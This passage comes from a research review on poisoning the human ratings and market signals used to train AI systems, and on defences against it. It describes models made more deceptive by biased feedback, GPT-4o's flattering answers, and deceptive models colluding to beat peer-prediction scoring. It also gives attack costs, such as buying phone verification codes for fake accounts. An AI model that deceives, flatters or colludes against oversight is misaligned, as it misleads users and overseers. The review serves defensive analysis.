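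To tell whether training changed a model's underlying estimate or only some of its responses, researchers can check whether the false answer also guides its other answers. In Tian and Rizoiu's game, it mostly didn't. Llama-3.1-8B preferred the false capital in 99.4% of direct comparisons, but its yes-or-no answers still led to the true capital on 88.4% of boards. Similarly, the model that Hillel and colleagues trained chose the false claim from two options but usually didn't repeat it in its own words. Both results suggest that training changed certain responses more than the underlying estimate. But a small model may contain conflicting information and have no single underlying estimate.

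*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured honesty more directly, by comparing a model's answer to a plain question with its answer under pressure to lie, for example when selling a product despite having information that it was harmful. Training on wrong answers in one field made models less honest in others. Training Llama-3.1-8B on incorrect mathematics lowered its honesty score on one part of the test from 56.9 to 34.3.

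When 1% of the training data was wrong medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score fell by 25% and Llama-3.1-8B's by 8%. Scores on general knowledge, mathematics and programming tests stayed roughly the same in the data mixtures the researchers checked. The medical advice was plainly wrong, however, and it is uncertain whether labels that are only slightly off, such as a market price ten points too high, would make a model less honest in unrelated areas.

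Hu and colleagues also simulated people talking to an AI therapist. Another model played the users and rated the therapist's replies. Some of these users had harmful wishes, such as returning to heavy drinking. The researchers then trained the therapist model on the highest-rated conversations.

| Share of biased users | Deceptive answers in a later test |
|---|---|
| 0% | 27.9% |
| 10% | 30.5% |
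| 20% | 28.8% |
| 50% | 33.5% |
| 100% | 36.5% |

The result at 10%, which Hu and colleagues emphasise, is weak evidence. The percentages imply that the test had about 180 questions, so the difference between 0% and 10% is about five answers. The rate was also lower at 20% than at 10%. The rise at 50% and 100% is more convincing. It suggests that a large group of users who reward what they want to hear can make a model more deceptive, even if none of them is trying to.

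### From small models to production systems

Larger models are not reliably safer. In Fu and colleagues' tests on the Qwen2.5 family, attacks raised mentions of the chosen name by an average of 31 points at 7 billion parameters, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. The Yi-1.5 models were hardly affected at either size. In Tian and Rizoiu's game, though, the smallest Qwen2.5 model was the most affected. None of these models is close in size or ability to the leading systems of late 2026, so the pattern could change at larger scales.

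How a developer selects and uses ratings may matter more than a model's size. Hillel and colleagues' attack would be very cheap if every rating went straight into training. Selvam and colleagues assumed that each Community Notes rating costs five cents of labour. At that rate, 200 false ratings would cost $10. If a developer trained on one rating in a thousand, chosen at random, the attacker would need 200,000 ratings to get 200 into the training data, which would cost $10,000. That many ratings on one obscure claim would also be easier to notice.

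Hillel and colleagues could not test commercial safeguards. They cite a finding by Alexandra Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned items an attack needs stays nearly constant as models and datasets grow. If that also applies to ratings, a large volume of honest feedback would offer little protection. But the smallest share of false ratings that Hillel and colleagues tested was one per hundred honest ones, and the share on a popular chatbot could be far smaller. OpenAI uses several reward signals, which should also dilute an attack that affects only user ratings, though the sycophancy episode shows that OpenAI can get the balance between those signals wrong.

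*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) points out that false documents planted on the web also have to survive collection, extraction and quality filters before a model can learn from them. The paper introduces HALFLIFE, a method for measuring how much of this text survives. Experiments like Tian and Rizoiu's, which put false statements directly into the training data, skip these steps, so they can't show how often an outsider would succeed.

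*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) found that models became less dishonest as the share of flawed training data fell. It cautions that cleaning the data does not fully solve the problem, and that its results, which relied on simulated users, may not apply to large-scale training on human feedback. A filter that removes gibberish or abuse would probably miss a few hundred approving ratings on a plausible but false financial headline, since each rating looks like an ordinary user's opinion.

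## Countermeasures and the evidence for them

Some defences suit a single platform, such as the sampled raters that X uses to recheck Community Notes. Others could protect several kinds of crowd signal. The table sorts these by the best support each has, from mathematical proof to no support. A proof covers only the simplified raters and platforms in its model, so it isn't necessarily stronger evidence than a live test.

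| Defence | Best support | Whom it mainly stops | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training based on medians | Proved for a simplified model | One rater who exaggerates | Far more ratings; strong minority preferences count for less |
| Peer prediction, which pays for reports that fit other people's | Proved for raters who don't collude; tested offline on AI models | One rater who lies | Extra computing or complicated payments |
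| Hidden test items with expert answers | Proved; used in a university course | Careless raters | Expert time; covers only questions experts can answer |
| Averaging a price over time | Tested live | Rich manipulators who push briefly | Slow to reflect news |
| Excluding thin markets | Tested live | Manipulators with little money | Loses most questions |
| Comparing independent signals | Weak live evidence | Manipulators who can move only one signal | Loses questions that appear in one place |
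| Identity checks | Live prices of fake accounts | One person with many accounts | Shuts out some honest users |
| Position limits, which cap each trader's stake | In use, but untested | Rich traders | Informed traders can correct less |

Of these defences, only expert answers do much to counter sincere partisans, who report what they believe. The defences restrain a platform's owner least, because the owner usually decides which ones to apply.

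### Taking the reward out of exaggeration

A method of combining preferences is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting what they want. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that existing methods of preference training are not strategyproof. In one of their examples, the model is trained on the choices of two labelers, one who cares only about detail and one who cares only about warmth. Answer A has 0.5 points of each quality, and answer B has 0.75 points of detail and no warmth. If both labelers are honest, A wins by 1 point to 0.75. If the labeler who likes detail pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins, so that labeler gets 0.75 points of detail instead of 0.5.

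*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) traces the problem to how training measures the strength of a preference. If labelers always chose the answer they preferred, however slightly, each choice would be a plain vote and nobody could exaggerate. Under the paper's assumptions, training would then be strategyproof. But someone with a mild preference may choose one kind of answer only 60% of the time, and training uses that frequency to measure strength. A labeler who chooses it every time therefore has more influence.

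Full protection against manipulation can leave labelers much less satisfied with the resulting model. Kleine Buening and colleagues' main theorem implies that with *k* labelers, any fully strategyproof method can, in the worst case, deliver only 1/*k* of the average satisfaction that the best model would, or 1% with 100 labelers. The proof uses a classic result about voting, which leaves only two kinds of strategyproof rule. One kind always follows the same voter, who may want the opposite of what the other 99 want, and the other always chooses between the same two options, even if nobody likes either. The theorem covers only the worst case, so it doesn't show how much a typical crowd would lose.

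The researchers therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates each labeler's preferences separately, takes the median for each quality, and chooses a model cautiously in case the estimates are wrong. Labelers gain little by exaggerating because an extreme report moves a median no further than a moderate one on the same side. The limit on what a labeler can gain by lying halves each time the number of comparisons labelers make quadruples.

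This guarantee rests on strong assumptions. Labelers must value answers by adding up known features with fixed weights, and their comparisons must cover the range of things the model might do. The developer must also be able to adjust each feature independently, which is doubtful for chatbots because more detailed answers also tend to be longer.

Leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best behaviour, the limit on lost satisfaction is

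√(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*),

where *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of comparisons per labeler. The first term is the price of using medians instead of averages, and the second comes from estimation error. To halve both, a developer would need four times as many labelers and 64 times as many comparisons from each, or 256 times as much data. A real system might need much less, because the formula gives an upper limit, but Kleine Buening and colleagues support the method with proofs, not experiments.

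Also, the first term shrinks only if opinions are balanced enough for the median to approach the average. If 60% of labelers don't care about a feature and 40% care a lot, the median stays at zero no matter how many people take part.

Even where the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only a single labeler who lies while everyone else's reports stay the same, not a group that coordinates its answers or one person with many accounts. The incentive is also to be honest about preferences, which may have little to do with the truth. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) still treats strategic feedback as an open problem.

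### Peer prediction

For many disputed questions, no outcome will show who was right. Peer prediction tries to reward honesty anyway by comparing people's reports with each other. A crude version rewards agreement, much as X's Rating Impact score rewards raters who match the final verdict. More refined versions reward reports that help predict other people's reports.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied this idea to language models. Suppose models A and B answer the same question. A small third model estimates how likely B's answer is, first without A's answer and then with it. If A's answer raises the estimate from 20% to 40%, A gains the natural logarithm of 0.4/0.2, or about 0.69 points. If it lowers the estimate from 20% to 10%, A loses the same amount. The reasoning is that an honest, informative answer should help predict other answers to the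 same question.

Qiu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with higher peer-prediction scores, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy. The model that produced the scores had only 135 million parameters. Training on the direct judgements of a 7-billion-parameter model worked less well.

The scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80) but hardly at all in the humanities (0.02), and in general knowledge higher scores went with lower accuracy (−0.56). Developers need crowds mostly for questions that a machine can't check, so the good result in mathematics is of limited help.

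Collusion is a more basic weakness. Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four models, with a 7-billion-parameter model producing the scores. A single deceptive model scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive models scored better. With a much smaller scoring model, the honest models outscored two deceptive ones, but results against three were mixed. The paper's theorems cover only participants who deceive on their own.

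People can learn to collude without talking to each other. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues gave each online player a random sweet and asked them to tell a clown which kind they had. In one version, a player's pay depended on their own claim and that of another player in a group of three. Players earned an average of $0.91 a round if everyone told the truth, but $1.50 if everyone claimed to have M&M's. After 20 rounds, about 46% of the groups had settled on claiming M&M's, and only about 5% on telling the truth. Two later versions made it unprofitable for everyone to make the same claim, but no group settled on the truth in either.

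When players instead got a flat $0.90 a round, two-thirds told the truth throughout. These players also played alone and couldn't see anyone else's claims, which may have helped. Honesty took no effort in this game, so flat pay might work less well when raters have to read a long answer or check a source.

Better-designed payments can't fully solve the problem. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) studied methods that compare only the raters' own reports and need no advance knowledge of how those reports should be distributed. They prove that if raters share another cue, no such method can guarantee that they earn the most by all reporting honestly. For example, students grading each other's essays could all grade by length, and Community Notes raters could all go by the political party of the post's author.

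*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that in a large class of peer-prediction methods, raters can never earn more by all telling the truth than by all swapping "true" and "false", because their reports agree exactly as often either way.

### Hidden test items and expert checks

A developer can give raters some questions that experts have already answered, or have experts check a random sample of ratings afterwards. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown studied random checks with a simple payment rule that rewards raters for agreeing with the expert on checked items and pays a fixed amount for the rest.

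Suppose a careful rater matches the expert on 90% of yes-or-no questions, while a guesser matches on 50%. Careful reading takes effort worth 4 cents per question, and each match on a checked question earns $1. If the developer checks a share *p* of questions, careful reading raises expected pay by *p* × $0.40 per question, so it is worth the effort once *p* reaches 10%, whatever the other raters do.

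Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that, under mild conditions, adding peer prediction to the unchecked items does not reduce the number of checks needed to make honesty the best pattern for everyone. This holds for all the general-purpose methods they knew of, each of which would need at least as many checks as the simple rule of flat pay for unchecked items. Peer prediction needs checks to pull raters away from a cue they all follow, while flat pay gives them no reason to follow one. The researchers also report that a grading system based on such checks worked well over three years in a large university class.

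Students who want good grades are easier to motivate to answer honestly than manipulators are. In the example above, deliberately answering wrongly lowers a rater's expected pay by only 8 cents, so anyone who gains more than that from a false rating still profits by lying. Planted test items also fail if manipulators recognise them and answer only those honestly.

Random checks are also poor at finding a small, targeted attack. Hillel and colleagues implanted a false financial claim with 100 false ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones. Experts checking 100 of the combined ratings at random would have had a 37% chance of missing every false one.

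Experts are too expensive to check everything. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a cheaper test of ordinary users, which would give less weight to the votes of people who often prefer answers from a model known to be weaker. This should catch careless voting, but a manipulator could pass the test by voting sensibly on everything except one chosen subject.

Expert answers are one of the few ways to correct a sincere partisan majority, but using them could weaken the trust that Community Notes gains from leaving decisions to ordinary users.

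### Averaging a price over time

Averaging over *T* days reduces the error from a brief push, but not from one that lasts the whole period. A push that lasts *d* days moves the average by the size of the push multiplied by *d*/*T*. A ten-point push therefore moves a 30-day average by about 0.33 points if it lasts one day, and by the full ten points if it lasts all 30.

The cost of keeping a price manipulated depends on how often other traders correct it. In the market from earlier examples, with 1,000 shares of each kind, pushing the price from 50% to 60% had an expected cost of $21. If traders corrected the price every day, holding it at 60% for a month would cost about $630.

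In a quiet market, one push may be enough to distort even a long-run average price. The five-point pushes in Rasooly and Rozzi's main experiment still distorted prices by about 3.75 points after a week and 3.45 after 30 days. A 30-day average that began on the day of the push would have been off by about 3.8 points, slightly more than the last day's price alone.

Averages are also slow to reflect real news. If the true chance rises from 40% to 70% after 20 days and the market follows immediately, the 30-day average is 50%, which is 20 points too low. That is twice the error caused by a manipulator who shifts the price ten points for the whole month. Averaging is therefore better suited to training data than to a benchmark that needs current prices.

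Taking the median of the daily prices changes which pushes succeed. If the price is otherwise steady, a push lasting 14 of the 30 days has no effect on the median, while one lasting 16 days has its full effect.

The best live evidence is Polymarket's switch to a 60-second average for its five-minute Bitcoin contracts, after which late bursts of trading stopped helping the less likely side. This before-and-after comparison comes from one of the world's busiest markets, where holding a false price for even a minute is expensive, so it is weak evidence of how month-long averages would work in small prediction markets.

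### Excluding thin markets and comparing signals

According to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*, prices are usually read as probabilities in liquid markets, where traders can easily buy and sell. A developer could apply the same principle by discarding markets with little trading.

Rasooly and Rozzi's results suggest roughly how much a developer would gain by using only active markets. A week after a five-point push, about 2.5 points remained in markets with trading in the previous 24 hours, compared with about four points in the others. Keeping only the active markets would have reduced the average remaining error by about a third, from 3.75 points to 2.5, but excluded more than four-fifths of the questions. Trading activity may not explain all of the difference. A rich manipulator can also afford to attack an active market or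 use wash trades to make a quiet one look busy.

Comparing signals works best when a manipulator can reach only one of them. If three markets give the same event a 50% chance and someone pushes one to 60%, the median stays at 50%. But traders who buy wherever the price is lowest may spread the distortion to the other markets. During the 2024 presidential campaign, Polymarket's price for Trump averaged only 2.4 points above Kalshi's. An alarm for five-point gaps would probably not have gone off for most of that time, even if both prices were wrong.

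The evidence from live markets for this defence is Rasooly and Rozzi's comparison of markets with and without a matching question on Metaculus, which was inconclusive. Signals can also share a bias without manipulation, as when OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings and user trial both favoured GPT-4o's flattering answers.

### Checking identities and capping stakes

Most platforms ask new users to enter a code sent to a phone number, but people who run fake accounts can buy these codes in a large market. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, tracks daily prices in that market across more than 500 platforms. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025), a code cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan. The average for X was $0.10.

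Selvam and colleagues assumed that each account in their attack on Community Notes would need a phone plan costing $3 a month. If the attacker instead bought verification codes at ten cents each, verifying ten accounts would cost $1 rather than $30. The saving may be smaller, because X accepts note raters only if their phone number comes from a trusted carrier, and platforms often block the cheapest numbers. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large supplier's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%.

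Stricter rules seem to raise the price of fake accounts. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID requirements. But a manipulator can often register accounts in a country where they are cheap and use them elsewhere. The researchers found evidence of this limit in prices before 61 national elections. Prices rose by 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, where other users can see which country a phone number comes from, but the researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram.

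Identity checks don't stop real partisans, and they can exclude honest people who lack the right documents or don't want to be identified. Selvam and colleagues also warn that tests to screen out bots would slow the rating of notes, which are meant to counter misinformation quickly.

Position limits need identity checks to work. Suppose other traders have $1 million between them, and a newcomer with another $1 million values a contract 20 points too high. The price ends up 10 points too high under Smart and colleagues' formula. If each trader could stake only $10,000, the error would fall to about 0.2 points. But if the newcomer secretly opened 100 accounts, the 10-point error would return. An honest trader who noticed it could bet only $10,000 against it.

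Nobody appears to have tested position limits by applying them to some prediction markets and not others. PredictIt and the Iowa markets have used low limits, but they differ from Polymarket in too many other ways for a fair comparison. American regulators are still working out their approach. PolicyRisk's *CFTC Seeks Ideas on Regulating Bets in Prediction Markets Nationwide* reports that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission asked how its rules on position limits and surveillance should apply to these markets. Katten's *Game Plan or Game Changer* notes that exchanges must already monitor trading in real time and list only contracts that are not easy to manipulate.

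Identity checks can also target people who might influence the event being bet on. In June 2026, Kalshi began requiring traders in sensitive markets to verify their employment, according to Traders Union's *CFTC proposes rule framework for prediction markets*. This could stop a company's employees from betting on its announcements themselves, but they could still ask a friend to place the bet.

### Restraining the platform's owner

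Many defences give the owner more control over the signal, because someone has to choose the experts, decide which markets are too thin and set the rules for removing suspicious raters. These choices can change the result a great deal even without bad intentions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied two sets of human ratings used for preference training. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

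Filtering out inconsistent answers may well improve the labels, since those answers can be careless. But an owner could try several filters and keep the one that produced the most convenient labels. If the owner publishes the raw ratings and code, outsiders can check how a filter changes the results, as they can with Community Notes.

Openness helps manipulators too. Selvam and colleagues calculate that an attacker could use X's public data to build a model that predicts how the rule will score a note, for at most about $20 of computing. They accept this risk because they see no way to raise that cost without making Community Notes less transparent. A developer that can't publish people's ratings for privacy reasons could at least announce its filters before collecting the ratings. That would stop it from choosing a filter after seeing the results, but it could still choose a biased one at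 the start.
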